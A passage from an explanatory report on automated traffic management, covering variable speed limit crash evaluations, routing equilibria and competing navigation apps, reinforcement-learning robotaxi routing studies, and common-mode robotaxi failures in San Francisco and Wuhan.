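| Sign inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

The 26 per cent appears to be the sum of the 14 per cent fall and the 12 per cent rise, which assumes that crashes near active signs would also have risen by 12 per cent without the system. On that assumption, the correct figure is about 24 per cent. But the total number of crashes hardly changed, while traffic grew by 6.6 per cent.

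The split between active and inactive signs is also sensitive to error. For the earlier year, the researchers had to estimate from old radar data when the signs would have been active. If their method counted signs as active slightly more readily than the real system did, some of that year's crashes would be moved from the inactive row to the active row. The table would then show crashes falling with active signs and rising with inactive ones, even if nothing had changed.

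The result is even weaker evidence about learning, because the learned policy ran for only the last three and a half months of the second year and the older program ran for the rest. Crashes had already fallen 25 per cent, from 272 to 204, between the summers of 2022 and 2023, before the learned policy took over (Tennessee Department of Transportation, 2023).

The road also got emergency pull-offs, longer ramps, upgraded signals and signs that close individual lanes, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (2026). Any of these could have prevented crashes, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects from those of the speed limits.

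Secondary crashes, which happen in the disruption after an earlier crash, halved from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. Early warning of a sudden queue should prevent this kind of crash, but the same objections apply to this figure.

A later evaluation using a year and a half of data found a 14 per cent reduction in crashes, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026). This estimate is more conservative than 26 per cent, but it is still based on a before-and-after comparison.

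Variable limits have reduced crashes on other roads too. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026) reports that the rate of fatal and injury crashes fell by 22 per cent on that stretch of road in Virginia. Some of the benefit in Tennessee may therefore come from variable limits themselves, whichever program sets them. Zhang and colleagues compared the two programs directly on warnings and reaction times, but not on crashes.

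## Automated route choice on the same roads

When a speed limit drops or a signal delays traffic, navigation services send drivers another way. Several services usually respond to the same travel times, and each changes those times for the others.

### A thousand cars and two roads

Suppose 1,000 cars drive into a city every morning by one of two roads. Road A takes $10 + x/100$ minutes when $x$ cars use it, and road B takes $15 + y/100$ minutes when $y$ cars use it. If everyone takes A, the trip lasts 20 minutes, while an empty B would take 15, so some drivers switch. Switching stops saving time when 750 cars are on A and 250 on B, because both roads then take 17.5 minutes. This is a user equilibrium, a pattern of route choices in which no driver can save time by switching alone.

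This split does not give the shortest average trip. Each car on A adds a hundredth of a minute to the trip of every other car there. With 750 cars on A, one car adds about 7.5 minutes in total to the others' trips, compared with 2.5 minutes on B. This added time is the car's marginal cost. A driver who moves from A to B saves the other drivers a total of 5 minutes but gains nothing.

Total travel time is lowest when a car's own time plus its marginal cost is the same on both roads:

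$$10 + \frac{2x}{100} = 15 + \frac{2y}{100}$$

Total travel time is lowest with 625 cars on A and 375 on B, which is called the system optimum. A then takes 16.25 minutes and B takes 18.75, for an average of 17.2. The gain over the user equilibrium is only 1.8 per cent, and it is fragile, because any driver on B could save 2.5 minutes by switching to A.

On some road networks the gap is larger. In Braess's paradox, a new road makes everyone's trip longer. *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (Wang and Anastasopoulos, 2026) uses a standard example, restated here for 1,000 cars. Each of two routes has a narrow stretch, which takes $n/50$ minutes when $n$ cars use it, and a wide stretch, which always takes 15 minutes. One route begins with its narrow stretch and the other ends with it. The cars split evenly, and every trip takes 25 minutes.

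Then the city builds a very short link that lets drivers use both narrow stretches and skip the wide ones. The first driver to try it needs only 20 minutes, so others follow. In the new equilibrium, 500 cars use the link, each narrow stretch carries 750 cars, and every trip takes 30 minutes. No driver can save time by avoiding the link, but closing it would shorten every trip by 5 minutes.

### Two services that are each stable alone

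An equilibrium is only useful if traffic actually settles there. Suppose a navigation service compares roads A and B every day. For each minute of difference, it moves 60 of its customers to the faster road for the next day. Let $d$ be the number of cars on A above the equilibrium figure of 750. Road A is then $d/50$ minutes slower than B, so the service moves $1.2d$ cars, and the next day's deviation is

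$$d - 1.2d = -0.2d$$

The service overshoots a little, but the deviation shrinks by four-fifths each day.

Now suppose two companies each run this service for half the drivers. Both measure the same difference, and each moves 60 cars per minute of it. Together they move $2.4d$ cars, and the next day's deviation is

$$d - 2.4d = -1.4d$$

Each correction is now larger than the error that prompted it:

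| Day | Cars on A, one service | Cars on A, two services | Minutes on A and B, two services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 850 | 850 | 18.5 and 16.5 |
| 1 | 730 | 610 | 16.1 and 18.9 |
| 2 | 754 | 946 | 19.5 and 15.5 |
| 3 | 749 | 476 | 14.8 and 20.2 |
| 4 | 750 | 1,000 | 20.0 and 15.0 |
| 5 | 750 | 400 | 14.0 and 21.0 |

After that, the number of cars on A alternates between 1,000 and 400. The swings stop growing only because no cars are left on B to switch when A has 1,000. The average trip takes 19.1 minutes, 1.6 minutes longer than in equilibrium.

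Either company could test its service alone and see the traffic settle. On these roads, traffic converges only if the services' responses total fewer than 100 cars for each minute of difference, but each company knows only its own response. Traffic would also diverge, though more slowly, with two different services that moved 60 and 45 cars.

Even without a competitor, a service that based its decisions on the previous day's travel times would make the swings grow by about 10 per cent a day. *Navigation Systems May Deteriorate Stability in Traffic Networks* (2020) addresses the general case by analysing how traffic changes over time when apps respond to congestion, rather than only the equilibrium it might reach.

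### What navigation apps do to city traffic

Apps seem to push real traffic towards the user equilibrium. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design* (2017) models a motorway with local main roads beside it. Without apps, most drivers stay on the motorway, which is slow while the local roads are fast. As more drivers use apps, the travel times converge. The paper also reports that new patterns of congestion have appeared.

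*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) cites many documented cases of local congestion linked to navigation apps. These cases show that apps can move traffic onto particular streets, but not whether the apps lengthen trips overall, because extra traffic on one street may relieve another. In a simulation of Salt Lake City, Google found that its routing cut average travel time by 6.5 per cent and carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7 per cent.

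Cornacchia and colleagues compared Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom by collecting their routes for trips in Florence, Milan and Rome and simulating the morning peak with anywhere from none to all of the drivers following them. The other drivers chose the fastest route, with some random error.

At full adoption, drivers used up to 14 per cent fewer road segments than with no app. In Florence, the share of emissions on motorways and other major roads rose from 18 to 36 per cent. In heavy traffic, emissions fell in every city when a small share of drivers used an app, but the effect of further adoption depended on the city. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom cut emissions by 19 to 22 per cent at full adoption. In Rome, where the apps sent more cars to roads that were already busy, high adoption raised emissions by 9 per cent with Bing Maps and 2 per cent with Google Maps.

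Unusually, this study used real products from competing companies. Their routes for the same trip overlapped by 76 per cent on average, so the services affect traffic somewhat like copies of one design. Simulations gave similar results whether drivers used a mix of services or a single one.

However, the researchers requested routes for future dates, so the services used typical traffic conditions and did not respond to the congestion they caused. The simulation therefore could not have produced swings like those on roads A and B. No published field trial seems to have varied how strongly competing apps respond to congestion and measured whether such swings occur.

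### Cars that learn their routes

Future automated cars may learn to choose their routes through reinforcement learning. A group at Jagiellonian University in Kraków studies this using simulation software described in *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025). Each simulated day, every driver makes one trip, choosing from a short list of routes. After the human drivers have settled into habits, some switch to automated cars, which then learn which routes to take. The automated cars accelerate and brake exactly like the human-driven ones, so any change in travel times comes from route choice alone.

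The group's 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues), uses a simple case in which 22 drivers choose between two routes and 10 of them switch to learning cars. Traffic on the shorter route has to give way where the two meet, but that route is still the best choice for each driver and for the drivers as a whole. Most of the standard learning algorithms failed to settle on it, partly because each car, by trying different routes, changed the travel times the others were learning from. Problems appeared with as few as three to five learning cars.

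The paper also notes that developers cannot rely entirely on training in simulation. Any remaining learning would have to happen on real roads, where it would be very slow. A run of 8,000 simulated days would take about 22 years of daily trips.

Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *URB*, tested four algorithms on larger networks. In simulations of three towns, 40 per cent of drivers switched to automated cars, which trained for 6,000 days. The table gives average trips in minutes, using the best of three runs:

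| Town | All drivers, before automation | Automated cars, best learning algorithm | Automated cars, random routes | Automated cars, fastest empty-road route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint-Arnoult | 3.15 | 3.12 | 3.58 | 3.01 |
| Provins | 2.80 | 2.92 | 3.04 | 2.76 |
| Ingolstadt | 4.21 | 4.55 | 4.81 | 4.37 |

Only one algorithm beat the original human average, in one town and in two of three runs. The average trip for all traffic became 2 to 6 per cent longer with every learning algorithm in every town.

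The last column suggests that much of this harm came from poor learning rather than from conflict between selfish cars. A fixed rule that always takes the route fastest on empty roads did better than all four algorithms in all three towns. A company would have little reason to deploy a learned policy that performs worse than this rule. The results are better evidence about the algorithms of 2025 than about the effects of competent automated routing.

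### Fleets with six different aims

A fleet's effect on traffic depends on its aim as well as its skill. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) simulates 1,200 drivers in the Hungarian town of Csömör, 377 of whom switch to automated cars after 1,000 days. It repeats the experiment with six rewards, built from the travel times of the car itself, its own group, the human drivers and all traffic.

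The human drivers kept their old habits for the first 3,000 days of training, and then started learning again for a further 2,000. Compared with the period before automation, average trips changed as follows:

| Aim of the automated cars | Their own trips | Human drivers' trips | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish: shorten own trip | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Collaborative: own trip and own group's | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
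| Competitive: own trip, and delay humans | −4.6% | +0.8% | −0.9% |
| Social: own trip and everyone's | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Altruistic: everyone's trips | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Malicious: delay humans | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

The first four aims had almost the same effect. The automated cars mostly crowded onto the best routes, and some human drivers moved to worse ones. Adding everyone's travel time to the reward hardly helped the human drivers.

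The altruistic fleet was rewarded for shortening all trips, but it lengthened them by 7 per cent. One car's choice has little effect on an average over hundreds of trips, so the reward contained little information about whether that choice was good.

The malicious fleet delayed human drivers, but its own customers lost far more time. A company that sells rides or cars could hardly keep doing this.

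### Rewarding cars for sparing other drivers

A car's marginal cost is the total time other drivers would save if that car were not on the road. Researchers calculate it by simulating the same day again without the car. It gives each car a more specific signal than average travel time does. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) added a version of it to the reward in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

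The extra term worked very well in the 22-driver example. With one algorithm, the average human trip took 70 seconds when the automated cars were selfish and 52 seconds when they were social, while the automated cars' own average fell from 64 seconds to 59. But the shorter route was already best for everybody, so the extra term only helped the cars learn a choice that was also in their own interest.

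The group then tested 10 automated cars among 111 drivers in Saint-Arnoult, where the two goals differ. Total travel time for all drivers fell from 27,494 to 27,489 seconds, about 0.02 per cent, which is well within the variation between runs. Six of the 10 automated cars had shorter trips and four had longer ones. One car saved 7 seconds, about as much as the net saving for the whole automated group.

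A larger test followed in October 2026. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, gave each automated car $i$ the reward

$$r_i = -e_i - \beta m_i$$

where $e_i$ is the car's own travel time, $m_i$ is its marginal cost and $\beta$ is the weight on that cost. They simulated Provins with 523 vehicles and Ingolstadt with 1,035. The human drivers learned for 300 days, and the automated cars then trained for 10,000.

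With 40 per cent of vehicles automated in Ingolstadt, travel times changed as follows from their level before automation:

| Reward | Human drivers | Automated cars | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish ($\beta = 0$) | +1.66% | −3.74% | −0.50% |
| Social ($\beta = 0.1$) | +1.06% | −3.79% | −0.88% |

The social term reduced the harm to human drivers by about a third, and the automated cars also benefited slightly. The same pattern appeared in Provins and with other shares of automated cars.

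These effects are small. Trips in the *URB* version of this network last a little over four minutes, so increases of 1.66 and 1.06 per cent add about 4 and 3 seconds. The extra benefit to the automated cars, 0.05 percentage points, is much smaller than the variation of about 0.7 points between runs. This result supports the claim that the social term did not slow these cars, but not that it made them faster. The reduction in harm to human drivers is more convincing, because it is about three times its variation between runs.

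### Why a heavier social weight backfires

In theory, the best weight is 1, because a car's own travel time plus its marginal cost equals the total time the car adds to the system. A car that reduces this sum therefore also reduces total travel time. On roads A and B, a weight of 1 for every car leads to the system optimum, while a weight of 0.1 moves only 23 of the 125 cars that need to change roads.

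The simulation results did not match this theory. When Psarou and colleagues doubled the weight in Ingolstadt from 0.1 to 0.2, human drivers gained another 0.1 percentage points, but the automated cars lost 1.3 points. Traffic as a whole lost 0.5 points, which made overall travel times slightly longer than with selfish cars. At a weight of 0.5, the automated cars and traffic overall did even worse.

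This probably happened because the cars learned badly from the reward. Marginal cost sums small changes across a thousand trips, and a small change at one junction can have unpredictable effects elsewhere, so giving marginal cost more weight makes the reward noisier. The cars may also settle on a pattern that no single car can improve, though several could by changing together. A developer therefore cannot choose a weight from theory alone and would have to tune it for each city.

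Calculating the reward also takes a lot of computation. With about 414 automated cars and 10,000 training days, it requires more than 4 million extra simulations. Psarou and colleagues avoided about 40 per cent of these simulations by giving the social reward only to the 40 per cent of automated cars whose choices affected traffic most, and human drivers kept about two-thirds of the benefit.

This shortcut also shows what could happen if only some makers adopted the reward. When only the most influential 10 per cent of automated cars received it, their trips became 0.2 per cent longer than before automation, while those of the selfish automated cars became 4.2 per cent shorter. This comparison exaggerates how much cars lose by adopting the reward, because the researchers picked the cars that had the most to lose. When a random 10 per cent received it, trips became 3.5 per cent shorter for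 the cars with the reward and 3.8 per cent shorter for the selfish ones. The only maker to adopt the reward would therefore still offer its customers slightly slower trips than its competitors.

### When human drivers respond

In the social-reward experiments, the human drivers stopped learning once the automated cars arrived. Each still chose routes at random, with probabilities fixed in advance. Real drivers would notice a faster road and take it, which could undo the benefit.

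Suppose 200 of the 1,000 cars on roads A and B are automated, with 150 on A and 50 on B. If the fleet moves 125 of its cars from A to B and human drivers stay on their current roads, traffic reaches the system optimum. But B is now 2.5 minutes slower than A, so human drivers switch to A until both roads take 17.5 minutes again, and nobody's trip is faster than before.

A fleet needs more than 250 cars to have any lasting effect here, because B carries 250 cars in equilibrium anyway. With 375 cars, it could send them all along B and hold traffic at the system optimum. Its customers would then spend 18.75 minutes on the road every day, while everyone else spent 16.25.

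Keeping human drivers' habits fixed can therefore make a social fleet look more useful than it would be. It could also exaggerate the harm from a selfish fleet, since the humans cannot change routes to avoid it. The Csömör experiment, unlike the social-reward studies, partly tests for this because its human drivers started learning again. They still lost about 0.7 per cent with selfish cars, so fixed habits do not fully explain the harm there.

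### Competing fleets

All of these learning experiments use either a single automated fleet or independent cars built the same way. Akman and colleagues list this as a limitation of *URB* and note that several competing providers are equally possible. The available studies of competition use simpler roads and mostly calculate what rational companies would do.

Wang and Anastasopoulos studied competing navigation services on the Braess network. Each service recommends routes that minimise the total travel time of its own customers, who cannot change provider. Customers ignore a recommendation if they expect another route to be faster by more than a set tolerance. In the 1,000-car version of the example, average trips are:

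| Customers' tolerance | One service | Two | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 28.6 min | 28.6 min | 28.6 min | 28.6 min |
| Follow every recommendation | 25.0 min | 25.0 min | 26.4 min | 27.8 min |

When customers tolerate only a one-minute loss, competition makes almost no difference, because no service can keep enough of them off the link. When customers follow every recommendation, two services do as well as one, but four are 5.6 per cent above the optimum and eight are 11.1 per cent above it. Each service counts only the delays to its own customers, so as more services share the market, each ignores a larger share of the delay its routing adds.

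These figures describe outcomes the services could reach, but they don't show that the services would reach them. To find these outcomes, Wang and Anastasopoulos had the services respond one at a time and move only halfway to their best response. They did not prove that even this procedure always converges, and real companies might respond at the same time and move all the way. Competition need not be harmful, however. Wang and Anastasopoulos cite work by Geffner and others in which efficient routing can survive because planners respond to one another's deviations over time.

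Companies may also have aims other than short trips. In Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski (2026), *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient*, operators earn money in proportion to their market share. Two fleets compete for 200 drivers, who can also drive themselves. If the cars split evenly between two identical routes, every trip takes 10 minutes.

A fleet can win customers by making independent driving unpredictable. Suppose it arranges for 60 cars to use one route and 140 the other, and picks the crowded route at random each morning. Trips now take 6.8 minutes on the emptier route and 14.8 on the crowded one, an average of 12.4. Independent drivers can't know in advance which route will be faster, but the fleet can assign the faster one to the customers most likely to leave.

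In simulations with one fleet, this routing won more customers than aiming for the system optimum. With two fleets the results were mixed, but a fleet that aimed for the optimum could not compete with one that randomised. Travel times then varied widely from day to day. Unlike the accidental swings on roads A and B, this variation would result from a business strategy. The most successful fleets also promised trips half as long as the best achievable average.

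The simulated fleets have an advantage because they have exact data on how each driver feels about automated cars. A real company would have to estimate this, and customers or regulators might object to the false promises.

Operators could also cooperate at the expense of outsiders. *Equilibria in routing games with connected autonomous vehicles may not be strong* (2025) identifies "exclusive clubs" of automated cars that coordinate their routes and can make traffic worse overall. At equilibrium, no driver gains by switching routes alone, but several cars may still gain by switching together.

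### Tolls, damped updates and central assignment

Poor equilibria and growing swings are separate problems, and a remedy for one may leave the other untouched or make it worse. The effects are easy to compare on roads A and B:

| Remedy | Cars on A if traffic settles | Deviation the next day, two services |
|---|---|---|
| None | 750 | −1.4 times |
| Fixed toll on A, worth 2.5 minutes | 625 | −1.4 times |
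| Tolls reset daily to the marginal cost | 625 | −3.8 times |
| Each service halves its response | 750 | −0.2 times |
| One operator assigns every car | 625 | No swings |

Tolls make drivers pay for the delay they cause. A toll on A that drivers value at 2.5 minutes moves the equilibrium to the system optimum, but two services that respond too strongly will swing around the new equilibrium just as they did around the old one. Tolls adjusted daily to match the marginal cost are riskier, because a road's toll then rises with its travel time and the services respond to both. Even a single service that was stable without tolls would diverge, because each day's deviation from equilibrium would be −1.4 times the previous day's.

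The toll also has to be roughly the right amount. Psarou and colleagues cite work by Sharon and others in which tolls set too low left traffic no better than it was without tolls. Unlike a social reward, a toll applies to every car on the road, so a maker gains no advantage by ignoring other drivers.

Damped updates, in which each service makes only part of its usual correction, stop the swings but leave traffic at the user equilibrium. The right amount of damping depends on how many services there are. If two services each move 30 cars instead of 60 for every minute of difference in travel time, traffic settles quickly, but with four such services the swings grow again. A rule based on market share would avoid this, because if each service moved 60 cars times its share of drivers, the total would be 60 however many services there were. Each service could follow the rule without revealing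 its algorithm, but one that broke it might get its own customers onto the faster road sooner.

Central assignment can deal with both problems, because one operator decides how many cars take each road. It can also spread the slower trips among drivers by rotating them between roads. If everyone took A on five days out of eight, each would average 17.2 minutes, less than in the user equilibrium. But on the other three days, a driver could still save 2.5 minutes by ignoring the assignment.

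The cars may not need a central operator if they all have the same unselfish goal. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) finds that, under standard assumptions about how congestion slows traffic, the equilibrium is the same whether altruistic automated cars among selfish human drivers choose their own routes or are all routed centrally. This result concerns where traffic ends up, but the altruistic cars in Csömör show how hard it can be to learn such a goal.

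Recommending routes to drivers gives less control over traffic than assigning them. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) notes that, in the standard theory, recommendations cannot change the equilibrium because perfectly rational drivers accept only the advice that suits them. Real drivers do follow apps, so the paper instead models drivers who learn from experience and use recommendations when choosing their routes.

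How much a central operator helps also depends on its goal. *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2025) found that a coordinated fleet could either benefit human drivers or systematically disadvantage them, according to a summary by Psarou and colleagues. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling, 2025) shows that an operator seeking market share can have a reason to make travel times unpredictable even when it has no competitor. In the simplest cases, it can win every customer by copying the routes human drivers would choose anyway. But when drivers differ in how much they like automated cars, random congestion helps it win over the reluctant ones.

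A city could change that incentive by paying operators partly for market share and partly for short average trips across all traffic. In 2026 simulations by Jamróz and colleagues, randomised routing was no longer profitable when the two parts had about equal weight, and the fleets could still compete for customers.

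## Robotaxi fleets that block streets and one another

The robotaxis (driverless taxis) in one company's fleet all run the same software and depend on the same support staff, so a single problem can stop many of them at once. The stopped cars then block the street for everybody, including the rest of their fleet.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco and left many traffic signals dark. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). When a Waymo car's software cannot tell how to proceed, it sends a request to remote staff, who advise the car but do not drive it.

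In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its account of the outage, Waymo explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but many requests came at once and a backlog formed. Cars stood still at junctions while they waited for answers, which added to the jams.

The trouble took hours to develop. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that the cars had coped with the early part of the outage but that response times lengthened in the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Waymo kept the service running at first so that passengers could finish their trips, then suspended it once it became clear that the power company's repair estimates were too optimistic.

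Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes in the affected area. SFCTA, the county transport authority, described these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo told The Voice that only a little over 800 of its cars entered the area between noon and 11 pm. On average, each car stopped about twice. Some of these stops may have had other causes. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which oversees robotaxi services, Waymo cautioned that only an expert review of each stop could determine whether the car had needed remote help.

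According to SFCTA, at least three of the cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Crews had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's phone line for such cases.

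Traffic would have been bad without robotaxis, and no published study separates the delay they caused from the delay caused by the dark signals. The cause of the stoppages is clearer. Waymo blamed the surge in requests to its remote staff, and the safety researcher Philip Koopman had suggested something similar to Fortune (2025) within two days. He saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the stoppages an "operational management failure". Other outside experts had first suspected that the power cut had disrupted mobile networks and left the cars unable to reach the remote staff.

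### How the backlog grows

Waymo has not published how many requests its cars sent or how quickly staff answered them, but invented figures can show how such a backlog develops. Suppose the cars send 40 requests a minute and the staff can answer 30. The backlog grows by 10 a minute, so after an hour 600 requests are waiting and the newest will wait 20 minutes for an answer. Even if the cars then send only 20 requests a minute, the backlog takes another hour to clear.

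In practice, a waiting car sends fewer new requests, which limits the queue. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and each sends one request for every 20 minutes of driving. With every car moving, that makes 40 requests a minute. As more cars stop, the rate falls until it matches what the staff can handle, and the number of stopped cars levels off:

| Requests staff can answer each minute | Cars waiting | Wait for an answer |
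|---|---|---|
| 40 | None | None |
| 30 | 200 | 7 minutes |
| 20 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 10 | 600 | 60 minutes |

If staff can answer only three-quarters of the requests, a quarter of the fleet will therefore stand in the street until the outage ends. The result is worse if stopped cars cause more requests, for example from robotaxis stuck behind them.

Waymo told the hearing that it had about 70 remote assistants for some 3,000 cars across the country, or about one for every 43 cars. That ratio can work well if cars need help rarely and at different times.

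### A common-mode failure

A common-mode failure occurs when many units fail at once because they share a design or a dependency. The Waymo cars all followed the same software rule, which made them request confirmation, and all depended on the same group of people to answer. The power cut triggered that rule across a large part of the city.

Such failures violate the usual assumption in reliability calculations that cars fail independently. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting stuck in a given hour. If the cars fail independently, one gets stuck on average, and the chance of ten or more getting stuck in the same hour is about one in nine million. If one event can affect all of them, this calculation does not apply. A larger fleet offers no protection either, because the additional cars send more requests.

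A test of one car would not have exposed the problem, because the car would have stopped at the dark signal, asked for confirmation, received a prompt answer and driven on. As with the drivers on Sugiyama's ring, the failure arose only when many cars were on the road together. Waymo says that it introduced the confirmation rule early in its deployment, out of caution, and that the rule had worked in smaller outages.

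Dividing the cars among several companies could limit this kind of failure. If three companies each ran a third of the cars with their own software and staff, an overload at one would stop only that company's cars. But the companies might still depend on the same mobile network, and their cars could follow conflicting conventions, like the separately trained fleets that each pass their own tests.

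### Robotaxis stuck behind robotaxis

Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that images from the power cut show some robotaxis blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars before others could move. This is difficult for a company that treats each car as independent, with its own request for help.

If ten robotaxis are stopped in a line and each has sent staff a request, answering the front car may free all ten. If staff start from the back, their first nine answers free no cars. The same happens if they answer the oldest request first and the front car was the last to send one. Staff therefore need to know which car is blocking which. If the cars have blocked one another in a loop, staff may have to get one to reverse.

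Smith wrote most of the analysis before Waymo published its account, and he labelled his explanations speculation. Besides lost communications, he considered whether the cars might have rejected the advice they received. He also knew that companies across the industry often lack good systems for sorting and assigning requests when too many arrive. He argued that poor sorting could cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone.

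Smith also wants the industry's standard definitions to set a minimum standard for the "minimal risk condition," the state that an automated car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. He says that a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not should arguably rank as level 3 automation, which relies on a human to take over, rather than level 4, which does not.

Robotaxis can block one another without a power outage. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) includes a video of three Waymo cars blocking a residential San Francisco street. Two appeared to have hit each other, and the third seemed to have stopped when it detected them.

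### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main change reduces the number of requests to remote staff. Jain told the hearing that the company can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars no longer need to contact staff at dark signals. In the example with 800 cars, halving the requests would leave 20 a minute, and staff who could answer 30 would have no backlog.

The company also said it had introduced a system for prioritising problems, trained the people who answer its emergency line and improved its ability to add staff during major incidents. It would not say how many people it had added, how many remote staff it had per car in service or how long the stopped cars had blocked traffic. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how large an outage it could now handle.

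Notifying the whole fleet creates another shared dependency. A late or wrong notice affects every car in the area, and cars without a network connection receive no notice. The city's emergency and fire departments wanted Waymo's software to receive their "avoid the area" alerts automatically, but the company did not commit to this at the hearing.

### Flat batteries on the Fourth of July

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic as crowds left a fireworks display near the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that one resident spent two hours in the jam.

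The cars may have run out of charge while stuck in the jam, which the new outage software would not have prevented. A robotaxi needs enough charge to reach its depot, and its computers and sensors use power even when it is stationary. In normal traffic, cars run low at different times and go back one by one. A long jam keeps them all on the road, and each one that runs out blocks the road and lengthens the wait for the others. This explanation is a plausible reading of the reports, but Waymo has not published the cars' battery levels or when they stopped.

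The company could have limited the damage by keeping cars with low batteries away from the event or by restricting how many cars entered the area. It has to make both decisions for the whole fleet, because a single car has no information about how many others are heading for the same streets.

### A hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

Robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, have stopped together as Waymo's have. On 31 March 2026, they halted across the city of Wuhan. Police put the start at 20:57, according to TechNode (2026), and some cars stopped in fast lanes and on elevated roads. A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, Reuters (2026) reported. Police found no injuries and gave "system failure" as the preliminary cause.

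The commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (数智研究社, 2026) is more specific but does not name its source. It says the cars stopped where they were, as a safety measure, because they had lost their connection to Baidu's servers. It also mentions several rear-end collisions and a passenger stranded on an elevated road for almost two hours.

*用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), from the Chinese outlet FintecDaily, reports that customer service told one rider there was a network fault, which fits this explanation. But Baidu had still not disclosed the cause when cars returned to some outlying districts in August.

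If the commentary is right, the Wuhan failure involved a lost connection rather than a backlog like San Francisco's. A backlog builds up gradually, which gives an operator time to add staff or take cars off the road. A lost connection stops every car within moments, and adding remote staff doesn't help because they can't reach the cars.

### When different companies' cars meet

In all these cases, the cars that failed together belonged to one company. There is much less evidence about cars from different companies, and most of it is social media posts from Austin, Texas, where Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox all run robotaxis.

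The best-known case dates from early November 2026. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) relies on posts by Chase Dowling, a passenger in the Cybercab. Dowling wrote that a Waymo car turned right into the wrong lane and ended up facing the Cybercab, while another Waymo came up behind. Dowling's photographs show the Cybercab boxed in.

This is weak evidence of a clash between designs. If Dowling's account is correct, one Waymo car's wrong turn caused it. A human driver in the Cybercab's position, with a car in front and another behind, would also have been stuck. The second Waymo matters more because it blocked the way out, as in the San Francisco jams.

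A video from October is closer to a real clash. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, shares footage from passers-by of a Zoox, a Waymo and a Cybercab in a standoff. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技, in *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), places the scene on a narrow Austin street with cars parked on both sides. It cites the person filming, who said that the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab tried to back up, and that repeated attempts failed to clear the road.

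That would closely resemble the doorway experiment by Altmann and colleagues, in which separately trained programs blocked each other. But the video does not show what each car's software detected or decided, or whether remote staff were involved. Herger mentions earlier "duels" between robotaxis without giving details.

No company account, police report or regulator's record of either incident appears to be public. Nor is there a count of how often different companies' cars pass each other in tight spots without trouble, so nobody outside the companies can work out a failure rate. People rarely film the meetings that go well. The two incidents show at most that robotaxis from different companies can get stuck together, not that they do so more often than robotaxis from the same company or human drivers.

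Regulators could improve this evidence with a small addition to the data California already collects on stoppages. If operators also had to record what was blocking the car and, if it was another robotaxi, which company operated it, the state could compare stand-offs within fleets with stand-offs between them.

### What regulators did in 2026

San Francisco has little power over robotaxis because California regulates them at state level. After the power cut, the CPUC asked companies and public agencies how the stoppages had affected emergency services (SFMTA, 2026). Waymo told a CPUC conference in January that there had been a "small number of instances" of cars obstructing emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo withheld the number of stoppages as a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded it for doing so. In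 its reply to the CPUC, filed with the police, fire and emergency departments, the city's transport agency, SFMTA, acknowledged that the city's own records could not fully show the effects either.

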